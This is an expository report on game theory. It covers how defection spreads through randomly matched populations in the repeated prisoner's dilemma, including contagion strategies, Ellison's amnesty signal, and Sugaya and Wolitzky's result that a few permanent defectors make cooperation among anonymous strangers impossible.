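# How Defection Spreads Through Populations That Mix Cooperating and Non-Cooperating Agents

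## The game, the agents and three ways defection can spread

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Historians usually credit it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who studied it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and it has since become the standard simple model of why cooperation is hard. Much of the theory concerns two players who meet repeatedly. This report concerns populations whose members keep changing partners and in which a few never cooperate. The harm those few do may be limited to their own encounters, or they may also end cooperation between other agents who would otherwise have continued it.

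The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the usual story, in which two accomplices are held in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the silent one gets a long prison sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole, and if both stay silent, both get a token sentence. Silence is cooperation and confession is defection. Ordinary trade can have the same structure. A seller can ship the goods or ship junk, and a buyer can pay or not pay.

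### A single encounter

Two numbers are enough to describe the game. The table shows what an agent earns, given its own action (rows) and its partner's (columns).

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 1 | −L |
| **Agent defects** | 1 + G | 0 |

G is the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator, and L is the loss from cooperating with a defector. Both are above zero, so an agent always does better by defecting, since it gains G against a cooperator and avoids losing L against a defector. The model also assumes that G is below 1 + L. This means that a defector and a cooperator together earn 1 + G − L, which is less than the 2 that two cooperators earn, so a pair cannot do better by taking turns cheating each other.

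To convert other payoffs to this scale, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) subtracts the mutual defection payoff from every entry and divides by the difference between the mutual cooperation and mutual defection payoffs. Suppose a lone defector gets 5, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each and a lone cooperator gets 0. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 2 gives 2, 1, 0 and −0.5, so G is 1 and L is 0.5. The worked examples below use these values.

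A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. In a single encounter, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, even though both agents would do better if they both cooperated. The agents need not be selfish, because the payoffs can represent any goals, including charitable ones, as long as both agents rank the outcomes in this way.

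### The same partner again

The same two agents now play every period, with no known last period. Each weighs the future by a discount factor, δ, which is the value of a payoff next period relative to the same payoff now. With δ at 0.9, a payoff of 1 in every period is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. δ can represent either patience or the chance that the game continues for another period. In his comments on a draft of Flood's report, John Nash pointed out that the two readings are equivalent.

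Nash also described there the strategy now known as grim trigger: cooperate until the partner defects, then defect forever. Suppose both agents follow it, with G at 1 and δ at 0.9. An agent that keeps cooperating earns a total worth 10. An agent that cheats earns 2 today and nothing afterwards, because its partner never cooperates again. Cheating is a bad bargain. With δ at 0.4, though, permanent cooperation is worth only about 1.67, and cheating for 2 is the better choice. In general cooperation is worth 1/(1 − δ) and cheating is worth 1 + G, so the agents can sustain cooperation when

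δ ≥ G/(1 + G),

which here means a δ of at least 0.5. The threat is credible too. An agent that expects its partner to defect forever would only lose L each period by cooperating.

The folk theorem generalises the example. If agents are patient enough and see everything that happens, they can sustain in equilibrium almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself whatever the others do. In this game that guaranteed payoff is 0, and mutual cooperation gives each agent more. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the theorem shows that cooperation is possible but not whether it will happen.

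Experiments with fixed pairs suggest that people respond to the prospect of future rounds once they have had some practice. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data on 2,415 subjects from 15 papers. For the first repeated game a subject played, with G and L both at 0.5, their fitted estimates put first-round cooperation at about 49% when the chance of another round was 0.105 and 62% when it was 0.895. By the fifteenth game, the estimates were 20% and 81%. They also found less cooperation where L was larger, although L does not appear in the condition above. A likely reason is that real players cannot be sure of their partner's strategy, and L is what they lose if they cooperate and their partner defects.

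### A new partner every period

In a random-matching game, an even number N of agents split into pairs each period, and each agent is equally likely to meet any of the other N − 1. Each agent sees what its own partner did but learns nothing about the other pairs.

Matching is anonymous if agents cannot identify their partners or recognise those they have met before. Deb and González-Díaz (2019), in *Enforcing social norms*, study this setting as a model of trade between strangers without contracts. When matching is not anonymous, an agent knows its partner's identity before it acts and can treat past partners according to how they behaved.

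*Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2017) illustrates the problem with an example in which Alice has to trade with Bob, a stranger she will probably never meet again. If Bob cheats her, she has little opportunity to retaliate.

Punishment by the victim alone deters little in a large population. Suppose 100 agents recognise one another, G is 1, δ is 0.9, and only the victim punishes. Bob gains 1 by cheating Alice today. In each later period he has a 1 in 99 chance of meeting her, and if they meet he loses the 1 he would have earned from mutual cooperation. The discounted sum of his expected losses is 9/99, or about 0.09, compared with 9 for two permanent partners. For Alice's punishment alone to deter Bob, δ would have to reach 0.99. Under anonymous matching, she could not even single him out for punishment, because she would not recognise him.

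The size of the population is only part of the problem. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, points out that when everyone sees every action, the patience that grim trigger requires does not depend on N. A thousand agents who all watched Bob cheat Alice could all stop cooperating the next day, and a δ of 0.5 would again be enough. The large population lacks that shared information. He adds that "patient" is also harder to define here, because a δ that is high for a pair may be low compared with the time it takes to meet the same agent twice.

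If anything can deter defection here, it is punishment by third parties, which economists call community enforcement. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, extended the folk theorem to agents who change partners, on the principle that a defection against one agent brings sanctions from others. When a cheated buyer leaves a bad rating on an online marketplace such as eBay, the seller loses business from people it has never dealt with.

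### Who is in the population

In this literature, a rational agent picks the strategy that maximises its expected discounted payoff given what the others do, whether that means cooperating or defecting. The term does not imply that the agent is wise or malicious.

A commitment type follows a fixed strategy whether or not it pays. The most important kind here is the permanent defector, which defects in every period against everyone. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, call it the "bad type". Other commitment types might cooperate unconditionally, or decide by tossing a coin. Experimenters also speak of conditional cooperators, who cooperate more when others do and less when others defect. This label refers only to their behaviour, which may come from calculation, habit or a sense of fairness.

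Some agents may defect permanently because they fail to respond optimally to the others. Heller and Mohlin list three causes of this failure: poor reasoning, unusual preferences, and wrong beliefs about what everyone else is doing. One can perhaps rule these out in a pair, but a population of thousands quite likely includes an agent with at least one of them. That agent need not be ill-disposed, because one that wrongly believes everyone else is a cheat will also defect forever.

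Threats do not change a permanent defector's behavior. Grim trigger deters cheating by reducing the cheater's future payoffs, but a permanent defector will defect regardless of its payoffs.

### Three processes that share one name

Writers often call defection "contagious", a word that covers at least three different processes. These can produce similar-looking collapses in cooperation, but what helps against one may do nothing against another.

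Defection can spread when agents who have been cheated punish whoever they meet next. Suppose Bob cheats Alice in period 1. Alice does not know who he was, so in period 2 she defects against Carol, who has done nothing wrong, while Bob cheats Dan. From period 3 four agents are defecting. The number can at most double each period, but it keeps growing until the defection reaches Bob. This is the contagion strategy. It is meant to prevent defection, because a rational Bob who foresees the collapse of cooperation never cheats. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, showed that a version of this strategy can survive small amounts of noise.

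Alice has a reason to play her part, because defecting in the prisoner's dilemma always gives her a higher payoff in the current round. Deb and González-Díaz show that this is special to that game. In their buyer-and-seller example, a buyer who has been cheated by one seller still expects the next to be honest, and she would lose by refusing to trust him.

Contagious strategies are vulnerable to an agent that their threat cannot deter. Ellison remarked, in a passage that Sugaya and Wolitzky quote, that a single "crazy" player who always defected could stop these strategies from supporting cooperation. Possible fixes are punishments that end after a while or that target the agent who deserves them.

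**Loss of incentive.** Defection can spread this way even if nobody has been cheated. Suppose each of 1,000 anonymous agents has an independent 5% chance of being a permanent defector. The expected number of permanent defectors is 50, but the actual number could easily be 45 or 55. If a rational agent behaved exactly like a permanent defector, the population would look as if it had one more of them, say 51 instead of 50. The others can hardly react to a difference that small, so defecting gains the agent G or L in every period and barely changes how others treat it later. Every other rational agent faces the same calculation.

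Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that in large populations of this sort, rational agents almost always defect, however patient they are. Game theorists call this kind of result an anti-folk theorem. Forgiveness doesn't help, because the agents are not defecting in retaliation. Cooperation requires that an agent's conduct affect its own future, so other agents must be able to recognise it or look up what it did. Sugaya and Wolitzky also note that if agents can recognise their partners and are patient enough, each can play grim trigger separately with every other agent, so the permanent defectors prevent cooperation only in their own relationships.

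**Copying and learning.** Agents may also copy strategies they see succeeding, without predicting how others will react. In evolutionary versions of the game, strategies that earn more reproduce faster. In a population of 90 agents who always cooperate and 10 who always defect, with G at 1 and L at 0.5, a cooperator earns about 0.85 per period on average and a defector about 1.82. An agent that copies the higher-earning strategy will therefore switch to defection. Defectors earn less as cooperators become scarce, but with uniform random matching they still earn more than the remaining unconditional cooperators.

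Defection can also spread when agents learn from their own results. In an earlier experiment, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that cooperation fell to low levels as subjects gained experience in games where equilibrium could not support it.

When agents copy each other, the outcome depends heavily on who meets whom. In a teaching script from the Cultural Evolution Society, simulated agents play their neighbours and then copy the highest-earning one if it earned more than they did. Half the agents start as defectors, placed at random, and a cooperator gives up 0.2 to provide a benefit of 1. Cooperation dips at first, then recovers, and cooperators end up dominating with a few defectors left. The copying rule is much the same as in the example of the 100 agents, but here neighbours meet repeatedly, so clusters of cooperators earn well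 from each other and the agents next to them copy them. Changing who meets whom can therefore help when defection spreads by copying, but it would not help if the agents were calculating and the encounters stayed anonymous.

Average cooperation can fall after a defector joins a group under all three accounts, so the average alone doesn't identify the process. Which agents change, and when, can help distinguish the three. If cheated agents punish whomever they meet next, the defector's own partners change first, followed by the agents they meet. If agents lack an incentive to cooperate, even those that have only met cooperators defect, possibly from the first period. If agents copy others, they follow either earnings or example, and those that copy success would not copy a defector that visibly earned less than its neighbours.

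## How one defection spreads when the cheated punish everyone

Punishment by strangers can keep a large anonymous population honest if every agent is rational. Kandori showed that this can work even when each agent knows only what happened in its own encounters. Agents don't need labels such as reputations or licences, which Kandori treated separately. Bob stays honest only because cheating Alice would set off defection that would eventually reach him.

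### How fast cooperation ends

Pei's *Lecture 16* (2023) describes the contagion strategy with two private states. Every agent starts in state c, where it cooperates, and stays there as long as both sides have cooperated in all its encounters. After any other outcome, it moves permanently to state d, where it defects against everyone. Bob follows the same rule, so after cheating Alice he keeps cheating.

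Suppose n of the N agents are defecting. Each of them meets a cooperator with probability (N − n)/(N − 1), as Camera and Gioffré (2014), in *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria*, set out. Each such meeting creates one new defector, so the expected number next period is

n + n(N − n)/(N − 1).

With 100 agents and Bob as the first defector, repeating this step gives the following figures.

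| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents defecting | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 15 | 28 | 49 | 74 | 93 |
| Chance that Bob meets a cooperator | 100% | 99% | 97% | 93% | 86% | 73% | 52% | 27% | 7% |

By period 10 practically everyone defects. (Feeding each average into the next step slightly overstates the growth, because the actual numbers vary by chance.)

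The number of defectors nearly doubles each period at first, since defectors rarely meet each other. Later the growth slows, but the remaining cooperators disappear quickly. An agent cooperates next period only if it and its partner both cooperate now, so the share of cooperators roughly squares each period, falling from 72% to 51%, then 26%, then 7%. The early doubling takes up most of the time to breakdown, so doubling the population adds only about one period, and the total time grows with the logarithm of population size. A million agents would need about 24 periods, compared with about 10 for a hundred.

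### Whether Bob starts it

With G at 1 and δ at 0.9, as before, Bob earns a total worth 10 if he never cheats. If he cheats in period 1 and keeps cheating, he earns 2 whenever he meets a cooperator and 0 otherwise. Weighted by the discount factor, the chances in the table add up to about 4.8 meetings with cooperators, for a total worth about 9.6. So he stays honest, but only by a small margin. The lowest δ that deters him is about 0.89, compared with 0.99 when only Alice punished him.

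Camera and Gioffré explain why enough patience always deters the first defection. However long the game lasts, a defector can expect to meet only a limited number of cooperators, because every cooperator it cheats stops cooperating. In this example the number is about 6.3, so Bob can never expect more than about 12.7 in total from cheating. But permanent cooperation is worth 1/(1 − δ), which grows without limit as δ approaches 1.

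A rougher calculation shows how the required patience depends on N. Suppose that Bob meets only cooperators for T periods and only defectors after that. Cheating is then worth (1 + G)(1 − δ^T)/(1 − δ), and it fails to pay when

δ^T ≥ G/(1 + G).

With T equal to 1, this is the condition for grim trigger between two permanent partners. In a large population T is about log₂ N. Taking logarithms of both sides, and using the fact that −ln δ is close to 1 − δ for patient agents, gives

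(1 − δ) log₂ N ≤ ln(1 + 1/G), approximately.

The right-hand side depends only on G and is about 0.69 when G is 1. Cooperation therefore needs (1 − δ) log N to be small, which means the breakdown has to arrive while the agents still care about future payoffs. The table compares the patience needed when G is 1.

| Population | δ needed if only the victim punishes | δ needed under contagion |
|---|---|---|
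| 100 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 0.965 |

By this measure, agents need surprisingly little patience for contagion to deter defection. If a period is a day, an agent with a δ of 0.965 cares about roughly the next month, while one with a δ of 0.999999 cares about the next few thousand years. Camera and Gioffré also show that the required δ falls if agents can see some encounters besides their own, because defection then spreads faster.

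### Whether Alice carries it on

The threat of punishment deters Bob only if Alice would actually defect after he cheats her. A Nash equilibrium doesn't guarantee that she would. Nobody cheats in equilibrium, so an agent can plan a punishment it would rather not inflict and never have to carry it out. Economists therefore require a sequential equilibrium, in which each agent's plan is its best choice at every point in the game, including points that the equilibrium never reaches, given a consistent belief about how the game got there.

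In period 2, Alice believes that she and Bob are the only defectors, so her next partner is almost certainly an honest agent such as Carol. If Alice defects, she earns 2 instead of 1, but Carol becomes a defector. If Alice cooperates, Carol keeps cooperating, and period 3 begins with three defectors (Alice, Bob, and Dan, whom Bob has cheated) instead of four. Alice can go back to defecting then. By cooperating in period 2, she gives up G but slows the collapse, so she has more cooperators to meet later.

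With G at 1 and δ at 0.9, the delay is worth about 0.49 to Alice, less than the 1 she would give up by cooperating, so she defects and the threat is credible. If G falls to 0.2 and δ stays the same, the delay is worth about 0.29, which is more than 0.2, and Alice would rather cooperate. Bob can foresee this, so the threat is no longer credible.

A large enough L can restore Alice's willingness to punish, because she loses L if she cooperates and her partner turns out to be Bob. But in period 2 she has only a 1 in 99 chance of meeting him again, so in this example L would have to be about 9, many times the payoff from mutual cooperation. Patience deters Bob, but it also makes Alice less willing to punish him. As δ approaches 1, delaying the spread of defection becomes more valuable to her, and the required L rises to about 29.

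As Pei states Kandori's theorem, the contagion strategy is a sequential equilibrium for any G and any population size, but only if L is large enough and the agents are patient enough. He notes that the L required becomes implausible as the population grows. Camera and Gioffré prove that an L of at least N − 2, or 98 with 100 agents, is always enough, whatever the discount factor and however many defectors an agent believes there are. This bound is cautious. The example needs a much smaller L, and with G at 1 Alice is willing to punish even when L is 0.5. Still, a theory of cooperation among strangers should not have to assume that an agent loses 98 times as much from being cheated as it earns from honest trade.

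### A signal that ends the punishment

Ellison's solution was to make the punishment milder. At the end of each period, everyone sees the same random number between 0 and 1. If it is below a cutoff, the agents in state d keep defecting. Otherwise, every agent returns to state c and cooperation starts again. Pei calls this an amnesty. The number lets agents who cannot communicate stop punishing at the same moment, but it carries no information about who did what.

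An amnesty means Bob loses less by cheating, because the collapse he causes may soon end. It also makes Alice more willing to punish, since slowing a collapse is worth less to her if it may end anyway. The amnesty must be likely enough to keep Alice punishing, but not so likely that the threat of collapse no longer deters Bob from cheating.

In the case where plain contagion failed, G was 0.2, L was 0.5 and δ was 0.9. If there is also a 15% chance of an amnesty each period, today's action affects the spread in the next period only if no amnesty occurs, so each agent discounts those effects by 0.9 × 0.85, or 0.765, instead of 0.9. Sparing Carol is then worth about 0.14 to Alice, less than the 0.2 she gains by defecting, so she defects. Bob still loses by cheating. In this example, both results hold for any chance of amnesty between about 8% and 18%.

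Ellison proved that a suitable chance of an amnesty exists for every G, L and population size once the agents are patient enough. He sets the chance so that Bob is exactly indifferent about cheating when nobody else has cheated. Alice faces the same trade-off between a gain today and a faster collapse, except that at least one other agent is already defecting. Some of the agents Carol would turn into defectors would become defectors anyway, through Bob and Dan. One extra defector therefore reduces Alice's future payoff by less than the first one reduces Bob's, so she strictly prefers to defect. If her partner is already a defector, the choice is even easier, because defecting avoids the loss L and changes nothing later.

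He then showed that very patient agents can sustain cooperation without the signal. They treat the game as many separate games played in turn. With δ at 0.99, for example, they could split it into 25 games. The first takes place in periods 1, 26, 51 and so on, and the second in periods 2, 27, 52 and so on. If Bob cheats Alice in period 1, she punishes strangers in period 26 but continues to cooperate with them in between. Each game's rounds are 25 periods apart, so its effective discount factor is 0.99²⁵, or about 0.78, which falls in the range that works when G is 0.2. The agents need only a shared count of the periods. This would be an odd way to behave, so the result probably matters more as a proof that cooperation is possible than as a description of a real community.

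### Beyond the prisoner's dilemma

In Deb and González-Díaz's buyer-and-seller example, punishing brings no immediate gain, which makes the problem much harder. A trusting buyer and an honest seller get 2 each. If the seller makes a shoddy product for a trusting buyer, the seller gets 3 and the buyer loses 1. A wary buyer, who buys only the cheap version, gets 1 from an honest seller and 0 from a dishonest one.

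Suppose there are 50 buyers and 50 sellers, and one seller cheats a buyer in period 1. If the buyer trusts her next seller, her expected payoff is about 1.94, because he is probably honest, compared with 0.98 if she is wary. Under the contagion strategy, being wary would also turn an honest seller dishonest, which would lower her later payoffs. She therefore has no reason to punish, even if she is more patient or the population is larger.

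The remedy is to delay the punishment. Play begins with a long phase of honest trade, in which cheated buyers keep buying. A shorter phase follows in which sellers deliver low quality and buyers knowingly accept it, and then honest trade resumes for good. A buyer who was cheated in the first phase becomes wary when the second starts, and stays wary. By then, if she assumes that the cheating began in period 1, she believes that the dishonest seller has met nearly every buyer and that they are all about to turn wary too. Her own choice will hardly affect how far the trouble spreads, and the sellers she meets are delivering low quality anyway, so she now does better by being wary.

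The second phase also covers the case of a buyer who has the bad luck to meet a dishonest seller in every round of the first phase. She will realise that it was the same seller each time and that nobody else knows about him. The seller does not know this, and he will keep cheating in the third phase and set off the collapse himself, so she may as well protect herself while she can.

This construction needs a large enough population, because the cheated buyer's reasoning relies on there being many others like her. In an earlier draft, Deb and González-Díaz put the required size at around twenty people for most games. For a given population size, the agents must also be patient enough.

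*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching* (Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) gives the most general result so far. It proves a folk theorem for almost any two-player game, including games with different payoffs for the two sides, and the result holds even when some pairs meet more often than others. The agents need no records, messages or public signal. The game only has to satisfy full dimensionality, a technical condition that roughly means each side's payoff can vary independently of the other's. So anonymity alone does not rule out cooperation, at least among agents who are all rational and sufficiently patient for the size of their population.

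### Mistakes and agents that always defect

Under the original contagion strategy, a mistake has the same effect as a deliberate defection. If each of 100 agents accidentally defects once in 1,000 periods on average, somebody will make a mistake within about ten periods. About ten periods later, cooperation will be gone for good, even though the threat of punishment was supposed to remain unused.

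Amnesties help a lot here. According to *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, the equilibrium remains nearly efficient when there is a little noise. As Pei states the result, patient agents can cooperate nearly all the time if mistakes are rare enough and independent of each other.

In a large population, mistakes must be very rare to keep defection low. Suppose all 100 agents follow Ellison's strategy, with a 15% chance of an amnesty each period. If each agent errs once in 10,000 periods, between 2 and 3 agents will be defecting at any time, on average. If each errs once in 1,000 periods, the average rises to about 16. In a larger population someone errs more often, so each agent must be more reliable to keep defection equally rare. The version without a public signal has no amnesties, so cooperation eventually ends, but very rare mistakes do little harm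 because it ends so late. *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes* (Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2024) studies a form of contagion designed to tolerate noise.

A permanent defector does more damage than occasional mistakes because it keeps defecting after an amnesty, which starts a new collapse in the next period. If the other 99 agents kept to the strategy with a 15% chance of an amnesty, about 38 of the 100 would be defecting on average.

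Rational agents who knew about the permanent defector, however, would not follow the strategy. Alice was willing to punish only because the amnesty was set so that an agent prefers to defect whenever at least one other agent is defecting. With a permanent defector present, this condition always holds. Carol, who has met only honest partners since the last amnesty, therefore has the same incentive to defect as Alice had after Bob cheated her, because someone else is already spreading defection and her restraint would only slow it down. If she expects the others to follow the strategy, her best reply is to defect in every period, so she has no reason to resume cooperation after an amnesty.

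Ellison saw this difficulty. After his remark about the "crazy" player on page 578 of his article, he warned that his results may depend heavily on everyone being rational and knowing how the others will play, which may be "fairly implausible" in a large population. Sugaya and Wolitzky quote this warning.

An agent's own experience can persuade it that the population contains a permanent defector. Pei points out that when defections are only independent mistakes, everyone can expect nearly everyone else to cooperate again after an amnesty. When some agents may be permanent defectors, each agent's view of the others depends on whom it has met. Suppose Carol thinks there is a 1% chance that the population of 100 contains one permanent defector, and that the other agents each defect by mistake once in 10,000 periods. In the first period after an amnesty, her partner defects. This would happen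 in about one in 98 encounters if the population contained a permanent defector, but only about one in 10,000 if it didn't. Carol should now think there is about a 51% chance that it contains one. She may stop cooperating even if her partner only made a mistake.

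## Why a few permanent defectors end cooperation among strangers

Contagion strategies break down when somebody always defects. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that, in large populations, no other arrangement among strangers can sustain cooperation with a few such agents present, even with milder punishments or better use of the evidence. Their anti-folk theorem covers every equilibrium strategy, every discount factor and, more surprisingly, any amount of information about what others have done. The proof is short and rests on four assumptions.

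### What the theorem assumes

Anonymity here means that an agent's payoff depends only on its own action and on how many of the others take each action. Random matching is anonymous in this sense if agents choose before they know whom they have met. Agents can still know the full history of play. Suppose a public screen lists, by name, who defected in each period, and it shows that Bob has defected forty times in a row. An agent that cannot tell whether its next partner is Bob cannot use this against him, so the theorem still applies.

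The agents also share a prior belief about who the permanent defectors are. This prior is symmetric, so the probability that a given group of agents are the defectors depends only on the group's size. In the simplest case, each agent is a permanent defector with the same independent probability z.

The distribution of the number of defectors must be smooth, so that n defectors are about as likely as n + 1.

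Finally, defection must be pairwise dominant, meaning that a defector must always earn at least a fixed amount c more than a cooperator, whatever everyone else does. In a large population playing the prisoner's dilemma, the minimum gap is about the smaller of G and L. The proof uses payoffs between 0 and 1, so c is this gap divided by 1 + G + L, the difference between the best and worst payoffs. If G and L are both 1, as in the examples below, c is about 1/3.

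### What changes when an agent copies a defector

Suppose Carol is rational and her equilibrium strategy involves cooperating at least some of the time. If she instead defects in every period, and n of the others are permanent defectors, the population will look as if it had n + 1 permanent defectors. Carol therefore earns what a permanent defector would earn in a population with n + 1.

How much this changes depends on what the agents expected. Let qₙ be Carol's probability that n of the others are permanent defectors. If she follows her equilibrium strategy, the probability that exactly n agents always defect is qₙ. If she copies a defector, it is qₙ₋₁. Let Δ be the distance between these two distributions, which is the largest change her copying can make to the probability of any statement about the count, such as "at least 52 agents always defect". If Δ is 1, her copying can be detected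 from the count with certainty. If Δ is near 0, almost nothing about it can be learned from the count.

When the distribution has a single peak, Δ is the probability of the most likely count. With 1,000 agents and a z of 5%, the most likely count is about 50, and its probability is about 0.058. If Carol is equally likely to be copying or not, an observer who knows exactly how many agents always defect can guess correctly whether she is copying at most about 53% of the time.

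Let Rₙ and Dₙ be the average payoffs per period of a rational agent and a permanent defector when there are n permanent defectors. In equilibrium Carol must not gain by copying, so

Σ qₙRₙ ≥ Σ qₙDₙ₊₁.

The right-hand side is a defector's expected payoff with the count moved up by one. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so moving the count back down changes the expectation by at most Δ. This gives the paper's main lemma:

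Σ qₙRₙ ≥ Σ qₙDₙ − Δ.

Permanent defectors therefore cannot earn much more than rational agents on average. If they did, rational agents would copy them. (D₀ describes a defector in a population without any, so the proof sets it to 1, the highest possible payoff.)

Sugaya and Wolitzky contrast this with reputation models, in which a patient agent copies a committed one because the others eventually respond in a way that benefits it. Carol is tempted to copy because the others barely respond.

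### A ceiling on cooperation

The lemma limits how much more defectors can earn, while pairwise dominance guarantees that they earn more whenever rational agents cooperate. Let γₙ be the share of periods, weighted by the discount factor, in which a rational agent cooperates when there are n permanent defectors. Each such period puts a defector at least c ahead, so

Dₙ ≥ Rₙ + cγₙ

for any n of at least 1. Combined with the lemma, this means that the average of γₙ over those cases cannot exceed Δ/c, the simple form of the bound that Pei (2023) gives in *Lecture 17*. In the remaining case there are no permanent defectors, and rational agents might cooperate all the time. The probability of that case is at most Δ. Adding the two parts gives

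share of periods in which a rational agent cooperates ≤ Δ/c + Δ = ((1 + c)/c)Δ.

When c is 1/3, the ceiling is 4Δ. In a very large population where defectors arise independently and their expected number is m, Δ is about 1/√(2πm). When m is 1, Δ is about 1/e.

| Expected number of permanent defectors | Δ | Ceiling on cooperation by rational agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | none |
| 10 | 0.13 | about 50% |
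| 100 | 0.04 | about 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | about 5% |

With one expected defector, the ceiling of 4Δ is above 1, so it does not limit cooperation. The ceiling also depends on the payoffs. If L were 0.5 instead of 1, c would be 0.2 and the ceiling would be 6Δ.

These upper limits are loose. *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020), an earlier version of the article, bounds payoffs instead. If mutual cooperation gives a payoff of 1, the average payoff to rational agents is at most (1 + G)/min(G, L) times Δ, which is 2Δ here. This limit does bind with one expected defector, capping the average payoff at about 0.74. With ten expected defectors, the cap is 0.25.

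They also show that, for a given number of permanent defectors, a defector earns at least twice as much as a rational agent when G and L are equal to 1. Carol follows her strategy only if she earns at least as much from it as she would by becoming a defector, which would raise the number of defectors by one. If this had to hold for every possible number of defectors, a rational agent's payoff would have to fall by at least half with each additional defector, from at most 1 with none to at most 1/2 with one and less than 1/1,000 with ten.

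An equilibrium needs the condition to hold only on average, so agents could cooperate mainly when defectors were unusually scarce. Even so, this allows little cooperation. Applying the averaged condition directly to these payoffs lowers the ceiling for ten expected defectors from 50% to about 11%, and for 100 the ceiling is far below 1%.

### Why patience does not help

The discount factor δ does not appear in the bound. Every step of the proof compares average payoffs per period and holds whether δ is 0 or 0.999999. Patience deters cheating between permanent partners because the gain from cheating comes only once, but Carol's gain from copying a defector recurs in every period. Greater patience increases the weight she gives to these future gains as well as to her future losses.

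Earlier impossibility results for large populations, beginning with work by Edward Green in 1980 and Hamid Sabourian in 1990, were narrower. According to Sugaya and Wolitzky, these results hold δ fixed as the population grows and assume signals too coarse to detect one agent's behaviour. They do not show that cooperation stays impossible as δ approaches 1.

One can also think of cooperation among strangers as a public good. When Carol cooperates, she alone makes the sacrifice, and each of the others is equally likely to benefit. She will cooperate only if her defection would noticeably reduce total cooperation. But the total cannot fall noticeably with each added defector from 30 to 70, because it would soon reach zero.

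### Uncertainty about the number

This range of plausible counts makes cooperation impossible, rather than the number of defectors itself. Suppose everyone knows that exactly 50 of 1,000 agents are permanent defectors, and a public screen shows how many agents defected in each period. Rational agents can then cooperate as long as the screen shows 50, and defect forever once it shows any other number. Each of them earns about 0.9 per period by cooperating, or about 1.9 once and nothing afterwards by defecting, so a δ of about 0.53 is enough to deter defection. In this case Δ is 1, and the theorem places no limit on cooperation.

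If each agent instead has an independent 5% chance of being a permanent defector, there may still be exactly 50, but nobody knows that in advance. The agents could try to count them by seeing how many agents defect in period 1, then threaten to stop cooperating if that number changes. Carol's best response is to defect in period 1 so that the count includes her. She can then defect forever without triggering the punishment, earning about 1.9 per period instead of 0.9. Every other rational agent has the same incentive, so the count ends up including all of them.

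A larger population makes the problem worse, even though it makes the proportion of defectors easier to predict. With a z of 5%, the number of defectors typically varies by about 7 in a population of 1,000 and by about 69 in a population of 100,000. As a share of the population, the variation falls from 0.7 to 0.07 percentage points. Sugaya and Wolitzky point out that only the variation in the number matters, because Carol adds one defector whatever the size of the population.

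The shape of the distribution can matter too. If everyone knew that the number of defectors was even, Carol would make it odd by copying a defector, and Δ would again be 1. Sugaya and Wolitzky call this case "rather artificial", but include it to show that smoothness requires more than a wide spread of possible counts.

### Where the assumptions fail

Smoothness fails when permanent defectors are rare enough. If the expected number of them stays at one while the population grows, Δ settles near 0.37 instead of falling towards zero. For example, in a population of 100 with a z of 1%, patient agents could still use contagion strategies, but cooperation would survive only if the population contained no permanent defectors, which has a probability of about 37%.

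This gives agents a reason to keep their groups small. Suppose the gains from trade grow in proportion to group size, and patient agents use contagion strategies, so that one permanent defector ends all cooperation. The expected gain is then proportional to N(1 − z)^N, which is largest when N is about 1/z, or about 20 members if z is 5%. Sugaya and Wolitzky find that the best size is also of the order of 1/z under the best strategies that remain optimal whatever the number of defectors.

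This is an alternative explanation for why trust often stays local. In the usual account, agents cooperate only with partners they meet often because they are too impatient to value those they meet rarely, so cooperative groups should grow as agents become more patient. In this account, even extremely patient agents may prefer a small group, and groups should grow as permanent defectors become rarer.

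The symmetric prior allows some correlation between agents. For example, z might be 2% in some populations and 10% in others, without anyone knowing which kind they are in. This only adds uncertainty about the number of permanent defectors. But Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) note in *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* that the result would typically fail if some agents' types were especially closely linked, because others could check one agent against another. If Carol and Dan are either both permanent defectors or both rational, and Carol defects while Dan cooperates, others can infer that she is rational. Software agents from the same developer might be linked in this way.

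Matching need not be perfectly uniform. Let R be the highest chance that any two agents meet, divided by the lowest. If a share α of the other agents cooperate, a defector meets a cooperator with probability at least α/R, and a cooperator does so with probability at most Rα. The defector is still certain to earn more if

R² < 1 + G.

With G at 1, some pairs can be up to about 41% more likely to meet than others. The probabilities may depend on past behaviour. A platform that made cooperators ten times as likely to meet each other as to meet defectors would break the condition, because cooperators could then earn more than defectors. The theorem would no longer rule out cooperation, but rational agents might still not cooperate.

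Adding other committed agents, such as ones that always cooperate or follow a fixed rule like grim trigger, changes little. As long as the number of permanent defectors remains hard to predict, rational agents still almost always defect. Committed cooperators can raise the average payoff somewhat, but Sugaya and Wolitzky show that the increase is at most proportional to the share of committed agents.

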